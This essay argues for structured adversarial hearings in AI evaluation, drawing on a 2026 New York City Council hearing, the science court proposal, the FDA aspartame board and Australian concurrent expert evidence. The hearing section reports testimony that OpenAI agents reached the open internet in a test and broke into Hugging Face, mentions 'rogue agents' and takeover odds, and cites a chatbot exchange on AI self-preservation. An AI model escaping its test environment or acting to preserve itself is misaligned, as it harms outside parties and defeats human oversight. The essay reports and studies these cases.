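# Structured adversarial hearings for evaluating AI systems

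## What an adversarial hearing is and why AI evaluation might need one

A structured adversarial hearing is a way to settle a disputed question of fact. People who disagree present their positions to a panel, which makes them answer the same questions and respond to each other, then writes down what it found and why. Courts and some regulatory agencies work roughly like this. In AI evaluation, the parties would be the company that built a system and the outsiders who tested it, and they might disagree about, for instance, whether the system can carry out a cyberattack without human help.

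No standing body holds such hearings on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The evidence on how they might go is indirect. It comes from courts and agencies that had to judge contested science or software, outside reviews of AI companies' safety arguments, an organised dispute between forecasters and AI experts, and experiments in which AI systems debate before judges who know less than they do. The leading AI companies faced public questions together in New York in the autumn of 2026, and that event was enough like a structured hearing to show which parts were missing.

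### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October 2026

The Council sat as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. It had ten bills on AI before it, Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. The session lasted ten hours and eight minutes, and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part after the office of the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned them of subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also took part. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company replied with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend.

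Three former researchers at these companies opened the day. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. The third was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI. All three also made claims that others could check. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer review it very carefully. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had reached the open internet during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

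The companies' staff then testified under oath, and Menin asked them to commit to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by third parties the company had not chosen. None of the answers reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color was a plain yes. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that the company does not launch models it does not consider safe, that it has delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again, and that its evaluations involve third parties and the American and British governments. Her answer leaves the decision with OpenAI, whereas Menin had asked whether somebody else's test could stop a release. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called independent evaluations one of the most important components of the process, which is not a commitment to abide by their results.

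Menin also asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said that she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these is remotely acceptable. In her view, nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Graham said that Anthropic had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and that it publishes how likely it thinks certain kinds of threat are. Alice Friend of Google said that there is not yet a rigorous enough scientific basis to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta did not want to be imprecise. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports him saying that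 he did not have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him.

No company could put a number on catastrophe, as short accounts of the hearing said afterwards, but those accounts left out most of what the witnesses disagreed about. Dwyer denied that the number matters, Graham said that his company already estimates some of the numbers, and Friend doubted that the science supports precise ones. Graham and Friend may not contradict each other, since "certain" threats and "certain" catastrophic risks need not be the same ones. A single follow-up to both would have shown whether they do, by asking for which threats Anthropic publishes a likelihood and whether Google thinks those figures are unfounded. Dwyer's answer also called for a follow-up. If a 1% chance is already too high, the important questions are whether OpenAI has made its extremely strong case for the model it is training now,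 and who outside the company has tried to refute that case. KSAT reports only that Menin rebuked Dwyer and that Dwyer repeated the point.

Only officials were in a position to press the witnesses, and they asked every question in the published accounts. The format did little to encourage witnesses to question each other, since the former employees had their own panel and the companies' representatives appeared later by video link. The Council asked about third-party evaluation, but the accounts name no one who had tested the companies' models from outside, although such a person may have gone unreported among the 106 speakers. The speakers they do name are former employees, company staff, city officials, the head of BetaNYC and a lawyer from EPIC, a privacy group.

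### The parts of a hearing

A hearing can settle a dispute, rather than just air it, only if it has a precise question, parties, a panel, access to evidence, rules for raising challenges and a recorded finding.

Menin's question about the worst case didn't specify a system, a use or a period of time, so a witness could give almost any answer. A more specific question would be whether a particular model, with the safeguards that customers will get, can break into a company network of a stated kind without human help in more than one attempt in a hundred. Two sides can disagree about that, and one of them can turn out to be wrong. The drawback of narrowing the question is that a panel may answer it soundly without addressing the catastrophic risks that the public cares about.

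A party is a person or body that presents a position to the panel and has a stake in the outcome. In New York the companies came close to being parties, but nobody was assigned to oppose them. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner spoke as witnesses about an industry. No one gave them a developer's evidence on a particular model and asked them to say where that evidence fell short.

The panel hears the dispute and reaches a finding or advises on one. Its members may be judges, scientists or lay jurors, but they must be open to either answer. A judge who announced the verdict before the trial would have to step down. Legislatures are designed differently, and a politician can properly hold hearings to support legislation. Before the session, for example, Menin told reporters that self-regulation was not going to work and that the Council needed to pass its bills.

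The Council could compel people to attend and put them under oath, which most discussions of AI safety cannot do. But the companies picked their own witnesses. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists three policy specialists and one head of a technical team. An oath adds little when a witness has no first-hand knowledge of the events. When lawmakers asked about researchers whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer replied that she had no part in the decision and did not know the reason for it (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). EPIC notes that none of the four could confirm that their company had liability insurance for catastrophic risk. A panel with the power to demand documents in advance would have known the answer before the hearing began. It could also have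 checked Kokotajlo's claim about the days that OpenAI lost against the company's logs.

Rules of challenge set who may question whom, about what, and in what order. In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness. This lets an opponent who knows the weak spot keep pressing on it, but it also lets a skilled advocate make a careful expert look evasive, because the witness answers only what the advocate asks. Joint questioning puts the same questions to opposing experts in one session, where each hears and answers the other. Australian courts developed a procedure for this called concurrent evidence. It would have been a natural way to question Graham and Friend on probabilities, since the two were already appearing at the same session.

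A recorded finding gives the panel's answer, the reasons for it, and what remained in dispute. The New York hearing produced a record but no finding. BetaNYC has published the full transcript of 830 speaker turns, which shows who said what but not whether Coxon was right about code review. Without a finding, each new body starts over. For example, KOGO's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026) mentions that a British House of Commons committee had invited the same companies for 13 October to ask whether models should undergo independent testing before release.

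### Why a test report may not be enough

Three roles recur in disputes over AI systems. The developer is the organisation that built the system. An evaluator is a person or body that tests what the system can do or how it behaves, and may work inside the developer, as Graham's team does at Anthropic, or outside it. An auditor is an outside body that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Usage in the field is looser. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls any formalised evaluation of a model an audit, and the reports it studies include developers' reports on their own models.

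An audit can supply evidence for a hearing but does not replace one. The auditor both gathers and judges the evidence, and although the developer may comment on a draft, no separate panel hears the two argue. Red teaming is narrower. People attack a system and report the failures they find, but leave open how much those failures matter. In peer review, expert referees comment on a manuscript, usually in writing and often anonymously. The author has to answer their objections, which the referees rarely have to defend. A consensus panel brings experts together to agree on a statement. This helps them find common ground but tends to hide disagreement, because members who differ often settle on wording vague enough for all of them to sign.

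Whether AI evaluation needs anything beyond these depends on what people mean when they say that a model failed a test. Menin's proposed commitment assumes that failure is obvious. Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a model broke into a practice network in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer replies that the evaluator had switched off the safeguards. The evaluator answers that thieves who stole the model would switch them off too, and the developer says its security makes theft very unlikely. Each of these statements may be correct. Whether the model failed depends on which threat the test was meant to represent, and on evidence about security that only the developer holds. Staufer and colleagues observe that the apparent outcomes of evaluations can depend heavily on how the tester frames and designs them, so such disputes should be common. One of the bills before the Council would require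 third-party validation of some systems before deployment in the city. If it passes, someone will have to decide what happens when a validator rejects a system and the developer disputes the finding.

*Audit Cards* proposes a cheaper remedy than a hearing: every evaluation report would carry a standard set of disclosures, covering who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 where a report had nothing on an item and 2 where it covered the item fully. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes selection and pay. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. The scores rate disclosure, not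 the quality of the testing, and current models are several generations newer than those in the sample. Still, a reader of most of these reports could not have told who chose the testers or what the testers had been unable to see.

If disputes over AI systems come mainly from missing information, better disclosure should resolve most of them and be less expensive than a hearing. The case for hearings therefore depends on the disputes that remain after disclosure, like the one about the stolen model, where both sides have the same facts but draw different conclusions. Nobody has counted how many there are. Hearings could also take too long. Developers replace their models every few months, so if a panel sat for a year, customers would no longer be using the model by the time it reached a finding.

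### What the panel does not know, and what the parties stand to gain

Every procedure of this kind faces two difficulties. One is the expertise gap, the difference between what the panel knows and what the parties know. Part of the gap is general knowledge of the field, which a panel can acquire by appointing scientists or hiring advisers. The rest is private information about the system, which even a panel of leading scientists would lack: how the developer trained it, which tests the developer ran but did not publish, and what the system's logs contain.

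Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, cited an exchange he had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). What a chatbot writes about AI in general is weak evidence of what it would do when given tools and a goal, and an opposing expert would have said so at once. But Williams also asked the companies which guardrail they would push back against the hardest, and why. That question needs no technical knowledge, and it uses the witness's self-interest as a source of information. If a company fights one rule much harder than the others, a layperson learns which rule it expects to constrain it most.

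The other difficulty is that nearly everyone who knows the system well has an interest in the outcome. A developer earns money by releasing the model. An evaluator whom the developer pays may want the next contract, and the industry's 2026 pledge to use outside auditors does not remove that worry. Critics have their reputations at stake, and sometimes money. Under a bill that Menin sponsors, whistleblowers would receive a share of the fines that the city collects from AI companies after their reports. Having an interest does not mean that someone is lying, and a panel cannot simply exclude everyone who has one, because it would lose most of the people who understand the system.

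An adversarial procedure relies on self-interest, because a party that wants to win has a reason to look for whatever the other side left out. This helps the panel only if that party has enough access to find the omission and wants to reveal it. If the developer and the evaluator would both rather not mention a flaw, because the developer wants to launch and the evaluator wants to be hired again, their questioning of each other will not reveal it.

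## The science court proposal and the aspartame board of inquiry

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, devised the best-known plan for making experts answer each other in public. In 1967 he proposed an institution that would tell the government what scientists did and did not know about a disputed technology, and leave the government to decide what to do. Journalists later named it the science court. It never heard a full-scale case, but in 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a hearing close to Kantrowitz's design, in which three outside scientists considered a dispute over the sweetener aspartame.

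### The rules and the reasons for them

Kantrowitz worried about what he called mixed decisions, in which a government must settle a political question that depends on science before scientists have reached a consensus. Governments usually asked an advisory committee. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, reports that Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public.

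His 1967 article asked for three things. The panel would judge scientific questions apart from moral and political ones, to limit political influence on the science. Nobody who argued for a position would also judge it, because an advocate can't be objective about the alternatives. And the panel would publish its result, so that others could use it and hold the judges to account. In 1975 he also proposed that a standing group of scientists devote themselves to judging, and that the advocates be allowed to cross-examine each other. Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* illustrates the split between fact and policy with the Reagan administration's plan for a space-based missile shield. The court could judge whether a shield was feasible and how its cost compared with that of alternatives, but not whether to deploy one.

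The sociologist Allan Mazur had independently arrived at nearly the same design after comparing the public disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) reprints his original argument for keeping scientists out of policy. He argued that scientists may be well placed to say how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but they have "no special wisdom or moral prerogative" to decide how many a society should accept.

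In 1976 a White House task force under President Gerald Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz and including Mazur, turned these principles into a procedure. Interested groups would bid to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor. The task force called the chosen groups case managers, and their desire to win the case would give them a reason to look for flaws. Before the hearing, the two sides would exchange lists of factual statements, and each would accept or challenge the other's. Mazur thinks that collecting the accepted statements was the task force's most important addition, because policymakers can use that list even if the panel never meets.

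The hearing would cover the statements still in dispute. A referee with no stake in the outcome would run it. The case managers would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but would be less likely than specialists to have taken a side already. The panel's published opinion would list the uncontested statements, give findings on the contested ones, and say where the evidence allowed no finding, but it would not recommend a policy. According to *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977), a finding would stand only until new evidence arrived. Critics doubted that people would treat the opinion as so limited. They feared that after an official verdict, dissenting scientists would be silenced and lose their funding, and some cited the Church's treatment of Galileo.

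About 250 people debated the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. The White House had other priorities after Jimmy Carter became president. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but a mediator never got the utilities and the line's opponents to agree on the procedure. Mazur, who took part in small trials at universities, found every time that the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be persuaded. A developer that is free to release its model is on the winning side and has little reason to volunteer, which may be why the New York City Council had to mention subpoenas.

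### Three scientists and a sweetener

G. D. Searle won FDA approval for aspartame in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, objected. So did James Turner, a lawyer who represented a consumer group. Both gave up their right to a formal evidentiary hearing in return for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never tried such a board before. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) reports that the agency first had to resolve doubts about Searle's animal research. Auditors spent more than two years on 15 key studies before the agency accepted them as authentic.

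Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated people for the board, though Searle and the Bureau were on the same side. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at MIT, as chairman. The other members were Peter Lampert, who headed the pathology department at the University of California, San Diego, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. The dispute was about brains, tumours and diet, so the members' fields were closer to it than Kantrowitz would have wanted.

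The FDA asked the board whether aspartame could contribute to brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal disorders, whether it could cause brain tumours in rats, and, given the answers, whether the agency should allow it and on what conditions. The second question came from Olney, and the commissioner at the time included it even though the Bureau disagreed with Olney about tumours. The third question broke Kantrowitz's first rule, because the FDA was asking the scientists for the policy decision as well as the facts.

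Olney, Searle and the Bureau did most of the arguing at the hearing, which ran from 30 January to 1 February 1980. Olney's side had to explain why, in one of Searle's studies, the untreated rats had slightly more brain tumours than the treated ones. Olney's consultant suspected that some of the untreated rats had received aspartame. When a consultant for Searle asked for evidence, he conceded that he had none beyond an FDA commissioner's earlier criticism of the company's laboratory work.

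The board sided with Searle on whether aspartame could cause brain damage. Even at the highest available estimate of consumption, 34 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, it found a very large margin of safety. One worry was phenylalanine, an amino acid in aspartame that can harm a developing brain at high blood levels. To reach the level that might endanger a fetus, a 60-kilogram woman would have to swallow about 600 tablets, or drink 24 litres of sweetened drink, in one sitting.

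The board found for Olney on tumours because Searle's studies did not rule out that aspartame caused them and gave some reason to think it might. In October 1980 the board withdrew the approval pending more animal tests.

### Why the commissioner reversed the board

In July 1981 the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, adopted the finding on brain damage, rejected the one on tumours, and approved aspartame.

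He and the board disagreed mainly about what to compare the rats with. In one study, 12 of 320 rats that ate aspartame had brain tumours (3.75%), compared with 1 of 119 that did not (0.8%). In the study that had embarrassed Olney, 2.5% of the treated rats had tumours, by the board's count, and 3.5% of the untreated ones did. The board used published literature to estimate the normal rate for this strain of rat at about 0.7%. By that measure, the first study was worrying and the second was worthless, because its untreated rats had five times the normal rate of tumours.

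Hayes thought that the normal rate of brain tumours was higher and varied more between experiments. The studies with low rates had flaws, and researchers who search brain tissue less thoroughly find fewer tumours. The National Cancer Institute had found a rate of 2.2% in untreated rats of the same strain from the same supplier. So the second study looked ordinary to him, and he judged both studies by comparing treated rats with the untreated rats in the same experiment.

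This was a disagreement about method, and neither side needed a moral argument. But the evidence was so thin that small choices decided the answer. Tests for whether tumours rose with dose gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 for the female rats. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if aspartame had no effect, and researchers usually start to take notice below 0.05.) Excluding one tumour, in a rat that died at 12 weeks of age, raised the values to 0.15 and 0.13. Hayes discounted that tumour because it had probably begun before the rat ate any aspartame. This is plausible, since the rats were first given aspartame at four weeks, but a more cautious official could have counted it.

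The board had also made plain mistakes. It believed that two rats with tumours had died at 8 and 16 weeks, which would have been alarmingly early, but they had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. It also accepted a figure from one of Searle's witnesses for the phenylalanine in a hamburger that was about three and a half times too high. Searle and the Bureau pointed out the error about the rats in their written objections, after the board had ruled. If the board had sent the parties a draft, they could have corrected it in time. Hayes's own decision had a different weakness, because he cited as further support a new Japanese rat study that neither the board nor the parties had commented on. He acknowledged this and said he would have reached the same conclusion without the study.

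Three statisticians on a six-member team that advised Hayes sided with the board, agreeing that Searle had not proved its case. One of them, senior FDA statistician Satya Dubey, found the tumour results so "worrisome" that he could not recommend approval, according to UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987). Congress's auditor, the GAO, later reviewed the approval, and its *Food and Drug Administration* reports no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to grant it.

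The law gave the participants no way to leave their disagreement unresolved. It put the burden of proof on Searle and defined "safe" as a reasonable certainty, in the minds of competent scientists, that the additive would do no harm. How much certainty is reasonable depends on how harmful an error would be, which no rat study can measure. The board and Hayes applied the same definition to nearly the same evidence, and each presented the result as a scientific conclusion.

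### Can a panel judge the facts alone?

Critics had predicted this kind of trouble. Earl Callen, a professor who wrote to *Science* before the Leesburg meeting, doubted that anyone could separate the facts so easily from everything else. Barry Casper argued that even choosing which questions matter depends on political values, and that a court restricted to facts would leave out what makes the issues important.

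Casper was right about the choice of questions. If the Bureau had written the agenda alone, the board might never have considered tumours, the one subject on which it found against the company. The episode also suggests a remedy, which is to let each party add a question that the others would rather leave out.

Mazur calls the objection a red herring. His main trial concerned a warning by Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists in Syracuse, New York, of a health hazard from power lines. They and their opponents had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly, which Australian courts later made experts do through joint questioning. Mazur asked Becker and Marino for a list of their factual claims and sent it to the other side, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and their opponents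 generally found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that he had isolated the factual issues. He had shown that opponents can write down factual questions without arguing about policy. He had no panel, so the trial did not test the harder question of whether a panel can answer them without bringing in its own values.

The aspartame board did have to reach conclusions, on both brain damage and tumours. On brain damage its values hardly mattered, because the safety margin was so large that the board could make cautious assumptions at every step and still reach the same conclusion. On tumours the answer depended on the choice of comparison group, on a single rat, and on how much doubt the reader would accept. A panel can separate facts from values when the evidence is strong, but this gets harder as the evidence weakens, and governments want a science court mostly for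 questions on which the evidence is weak.

Mazur came to think that the court should have no judges. In his trials, the few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that lacked the data to settle them, so he thought a referee and two lists would be enough. The aspartame case gives a reason to keep the judges. Olney kept contesting parts of the brain-damage finding after the board had ruled, despite the 600 tablets. Without a panel, that question would have stayed on the list of disputed facts next to the tumours, and readers would not have known that the evidence was far stronger on brain damage than on tumours.

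### Pamuk's citizen jury

Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist, accepts the critics' objection and redesigns the court around it. In her version, described in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, rival experts argue about a policy, such as whether to keep schools open during a pandemic, and then cross-examine each other. A jury of randomly selected citizens deliberates and recommends what to do. In an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she defends the change by arguing that people can't debate the science separately from its intended use, and that a court made up only of scientists is elitist.

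She also wants the public to see experts disagree, because of what has happened when advisers hid their disagreements. In 1976, the head of the US disease-control agency telephoned the members of an advisory committee to make sure they would not oppose vaccinating the whole country against swine flu. President Ford approved the plan, and 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A later report blamed overconfident scientists and the suppression of dissent within the committee.

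A jury like this would suit the last step of the aspartame dispute, because citizens are at least as entitled as three professors to decide how much doubt about cancer they will tolerate in a sweetener. It would be less suited to judging the normal tumour rate in a strain of laboratory rat. Pamuk agrees that her court would need a public with a better grasp of science, though not jurors with doctorates. Experiments with AI debate face a similar problem when they use lay judges. Greater scientific literacy would not have caught the wrong ages for the two rats, which three eminent scientists had missed. Only someone who checked the records could have found the error, so a lay jury would depend even more than a scientific panel on well-prepared opponents.

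Her design also loses information. As she describes it to Undark, the jury picks one of two positions. The aspartame board agreed with each side on one question, so it could not have given its answer in that form. When a jury rejects a proposal, nobody can tell whether the jurors disbelieved the evidence or disliked the risk, so an AI developer would not know whether to run better tests or build a safer model. It would be better to use both designs in turn. Scientists would first rule on the contested facts, and citizens or their representatives would then use those findings to decide the policy. This would take longer, and the aspartame dispute had already taken seven years.

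### A question about an AI system

Suppose a panel has to decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a dangerous task, such as growing a harmful virus. The panel can't decide this on the facts alone, because "meaningful" depends on how much extra danger is acceptable. Mazur's example of a factual question was whether industrial chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a community in New York State, made the neighbours ill. A similar question about the model would be how many more people without laboratory training complete a harmless version of the task with the model and the internet than with the internet alone. A randomised trial can answer this, and people who disagree about whether to release the model can accept the answer.

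A critic might say that novices are the wrong people to worry about because the model is more dangerous when trained biologists use it. This is Casper's objection again, and the critic should be able to add the question of trained biologists to the agenda too.

The choice of comparison would cause as much trouble as it did with the rats. A new model may help novices a great deal compared with the internet alone, but hardly at all compared with models that anyone can already use. The developer will prefer the second comparison, and its critics will prefer the first. Both are factual, so the panel should report both. Value judgments are harder to keep out of the step from the harmless task to the real one, much like the step from rats to people. Biologists can say which skills the two tasks share, but someone who fears a catastrophe will want a closer match before a poor result on the harmless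 task reassures them.

The verdict then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that 20 of 75 novices succeed with the model and 15 of 75 without it. The difference could easily be luck, but it is also compatible with a true rise of about 20 percentage points in the success rate. The developer wins if critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, but loses if it has to prove to a reasonable certainty that the model is safe, as Searle did. If a panel reports only "no significant difference", readers can easily place the burden on the critics without noticing. Under Kantrowitz's rules, the panel should instead report the range of effects that the data allow and how large a trial would narrow it, and leave a regulator or a citizen jury to decide whether to release the model while a 20-point rise is still possible.

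## Expert witnesses questioned together in Australian courts

In Mazur's trial, opposing scientists exchanged written claims but never faced a panel. Australian courts and tribunals make opposing experts meet before the trial and write a joint report listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why. The experts then give evidence side by side, answering the same questions and responding to each other. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence, or informally the hot tub.

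A single judge usually decides the case, because most of Australia had effectively abolished juries in civil cases by the late 1980s. American judges often hold a separate hearing on whether a jury should hear an expert, while Australian judges tend to admit the evidence and decide later how much weight to give it. So a person trained in law regularly has to choose between two surgeons or two economists. Edmond (2009), in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, traces joint questioning to experiments in the 1970s. The Federal Court of Australia added it to its rules in 1998.

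### What goes wrong when experts testify in turn

In a traditional trial, each side calls its own expert. That side's lawyer takes the expert through the evidence, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines. The other side's expert may not appear until weeks later, when the judge may only half remember what the first one said.

Rares (2017), in *Using the "Hot Tub"*, lists other faults. Lawyers spend hours on each expert's assumptions, the important points get lost in the detail, and experts have to answer questions based on a misunderstanding of their evidence. Rares, a Federal Court judge, recalls how the English barrister Norman Birkett began his cross-examination of an engineer about a car fire by asking for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The engineer did not understand the question, which ruined him as a witness. Another engineer sitting beside him could have pointed out that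 the answer depends on the proportions of copper and zinc in the brass, which Birkett hadn't given.

In a 1999 survey of Australian judges about such problems, 35% named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. Another 35% named the way lawyers and experts presented or tested the evidence: 14% blamed poor questioning by the expert's own lawyer, 11% poor cross-examination, and 10% experts' difficult language. More than a quarter of the judges said they had encountered bias, according to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2004), a federal body that reviewed government decisions.

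The survey records judges' impressions. A judge who hears an expert favour the client can't tell whether the fee changed the expert's mind or the lawyer picked someone who already held that view, which is why researchers have run experiments on partisan experts. The survey is still useful for judging the reform because it shows that partisanship and hard-to-follow evidence were problems of about equal size. Even if experts stayed as partisan as before, a procedure that made their evidence easier to follow would address much of what the judges complained about.

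### The procedure, step by step

Each expert first writes a separate report. The court then orders the experts to meet without lawyers or clients, and in New South Wales the rules forbid them to follow instructions to avoid agreeing. The meeting is meant to identify disputes that come only from different assumptions. As a barrister, Rares often saw two experts disagree because their clients had given them different facts. Neither side had asked its expert what would follow if the other side's facts were true.

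The joint report from this meeting keeps the important points from getting lost. Rares finds that the experts' disagreement usually shrinks to one or a few points of principle, though it often looks vast when a judge compares their separate reports. The State Administrative Tribunal, Western Australia's main tribunal, makes the meeting and the report standard practice, as its *Expert Conferrals* explains. De Villiers (2016) notes in *Accessibility to Law* that experts who have signed the report may not contradict it at the hearing. Several Australian jurisdictions also stop the parties from using anything else the experts said at the meeting, so an expert can try out a concession without having it quoted later.

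Next, the parties or the judge turn the disputed points into a numbered agenda. The judge hears every expert on the first point before moving to the second, so the judge no longer has to compare one expert's evidence with notes on another's from a month earlier.

The experts usually testify after the other witnesses, so they can respond to the facts that came out at trial. They take the oath together and sit together, often in the empty jury box, and share one microphone so that only one can speak at a time. Peter Heerey, another Federal Court judge, thought moving experts away from their own side and next to a respected colleague made them less partisan.

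Each expert then makes an opening statement about the main issues and comments on what the others have said. This is meant to let experts go beyond the questions a lawyer chooses to ask. In an English case between Google and the mapping company Streetmap, however, the judge gave each economist 10 to 15 minutes and afterwards doubted that the statements had helped much. He and another English judge worried that an opening statement could make an expert sound like an advocate.

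The judge then leads a discussion of each item on the agenda. In one Federal Court case, two experts disagreed about whether a financial adviser should have counted clients' homes when assessing the risk of their investments. The discussion revealed that one expert was asking how risky all of a client's assets were taken together, which includes the home. The other was asking how likely the investments were to fail so badly that the client would have to sell the home, which means leaving the home out. Once they saw that they were answering different questions, they largely agreed on the analysis.

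Experts may also question each other. In the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, each side's expert questioned the other in turn, without lawyers intervening. This helps when the lawyers don't know the subject well enough to press a point. An engineer with 43 years' experience as a witness said that barristers had often needed several attempts to grasp a technical issue, and that explaining his disagreement directly to the judge was a great improvement. Not all experts use the opportunity. One barrister told Edmond that when experts do talk to each other in the witness box, it is usually about something trivial, such as borrowing a pencil.

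Cross-examination comes last, at the end of each topic or of the whole session. A lawyer who gets an unwelcome or confusing answer can immediately ask the other expert about it. Rares thinks this discourages experts from evading questions and stops lawyers from chasing a point only because they didn't understand the answer. Before the session ends, the judge usually asks whether anyone wants to add or correct something.

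### What the studies measured

Questioning experts together may save a lot of time, but the savings are hard to measure. In a dispute between wine producers over who could use the name Coonawarra, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal expected a six-month hearing and finished in five weeks. In a case about importing eight Asian elephants for zoos, it heard 16 experts in four days. The six months was only a forecast, and nobody ran either case the traditional way for comparison. Cases with so many experts also offer the most time to save.

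The same tribunal also studied the procedure in ordinary cases, mostly claims by injured employees and veterans in which doctors disagreed. Its members picked the cases that they thought suitable, and filled in a questionnaire when each one was over. By early 2004 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had 26 responses:

| Question to tribunal members | Result (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the procedure | 18 very satisfied, 8 satisfied |
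| Length of the hearing | 17 no change, 8 shorter, 1 longer |
| Easier to compare the experts' evidence | 24 yes |
| Improved the decision-making process | 24 yes |
| Made the evidence more objective | 21 yes |
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 19 yes |

Most members saw no saving in time, although Peter McClellan, the judge who did most to promote the procedure, had said that it could cut the time for expert evidence to a half or even a fifth. Approval was nearly unanimous, but it came from people who had chosen to use the procedure and had selected the cases for it. Members explained their decision not to use it in 32 cases, and their most common reason, given ten times, was that one expert was more qualified than the other. The study therefore left out many of the cases in which the procedure was most likely to go wrong. The tribunal's president, Garry Downes, said in a published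 speech (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006) that the finished study covered nearly 50 cases and found the procedure "generally effective and broadly liked, even by lawyers".

Experts also generally like the procedure. Bertus De Villiers, a member of the Western Australian tribunal, interviewed experts who had appeared there between 2005 and 2015. Of the 63 people he invited, 53 took part, and 96% of the experts said the pre-hearing meeting had been helpful or extremely helpful in finding agreement and narrowing the dispute. Experts who expected to appear there again may have hesitated to criticise the tribunal to one of its members. But Edmond, who was not a tribunal member, conducted more than fifty interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales and also found that experts generally favoured giving evidence together. They were less sure about the private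 meetings, and lawyers tended to dislike the whole procedure.

Courts in Manchester, England, tried the technique from 2010. *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot* (Genn, 2012) draws on only three trials and 16 questionnaires from the people involved. In a boundary dispute over about 10 centimetres, the judge thought the procedure had halved the court time. It was less clear whether the parties saved money. One respondent put the saving at £7,000 to £10,000, but others pointed out that experts charge by the day, so finishing at lunchtime does not reduce their fees. Most of the barristers thought the questioning had been less rigorous than usual, while judges, solicitors and experts were divided.

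A later and larger English review, the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), collected survey responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. According to the law firm Stewarts, the review concluded that the procedure improved how experts gave evidence, focused the dispute, saved court time and helped judges decide. However, nearly 40% of the experts said that the judge had not asked them the same questions as their opponent, and 35% had learned only on the day of the trial or hearing that they would give evidence this way. HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017) reports that English rule-makers then adopted several of the review's recommendations. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, by Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, describes the changes as an attempt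 to steer courts towards questioning led by the judge.

These studies recorded satisfaction, time, cost and what the participants thought of the evidence, but none measured accuracy. A judge may find a decision easier to write because they understood the dispute better, or because they heard less that complicated it. To tell which, researchers would need disputes with known answers. They could, for example, forge some signatures, have handwriting experts disagree about them in front of mock judges, and see whether joint questioning led to more correct verdicts than separate testimony.

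The studies also don't show which step produces the benefit. English experts were already meeting and writing joint reports before courts there began questioning them together, and one English judge said these reports were often among the most valuable documents in a case. Mazur thought two lists and a referee would be enough. The courts' experience doesn't refute this, because no one has compared a joint report alone with a joint report followed by joint questioning.

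### Edmond's objections

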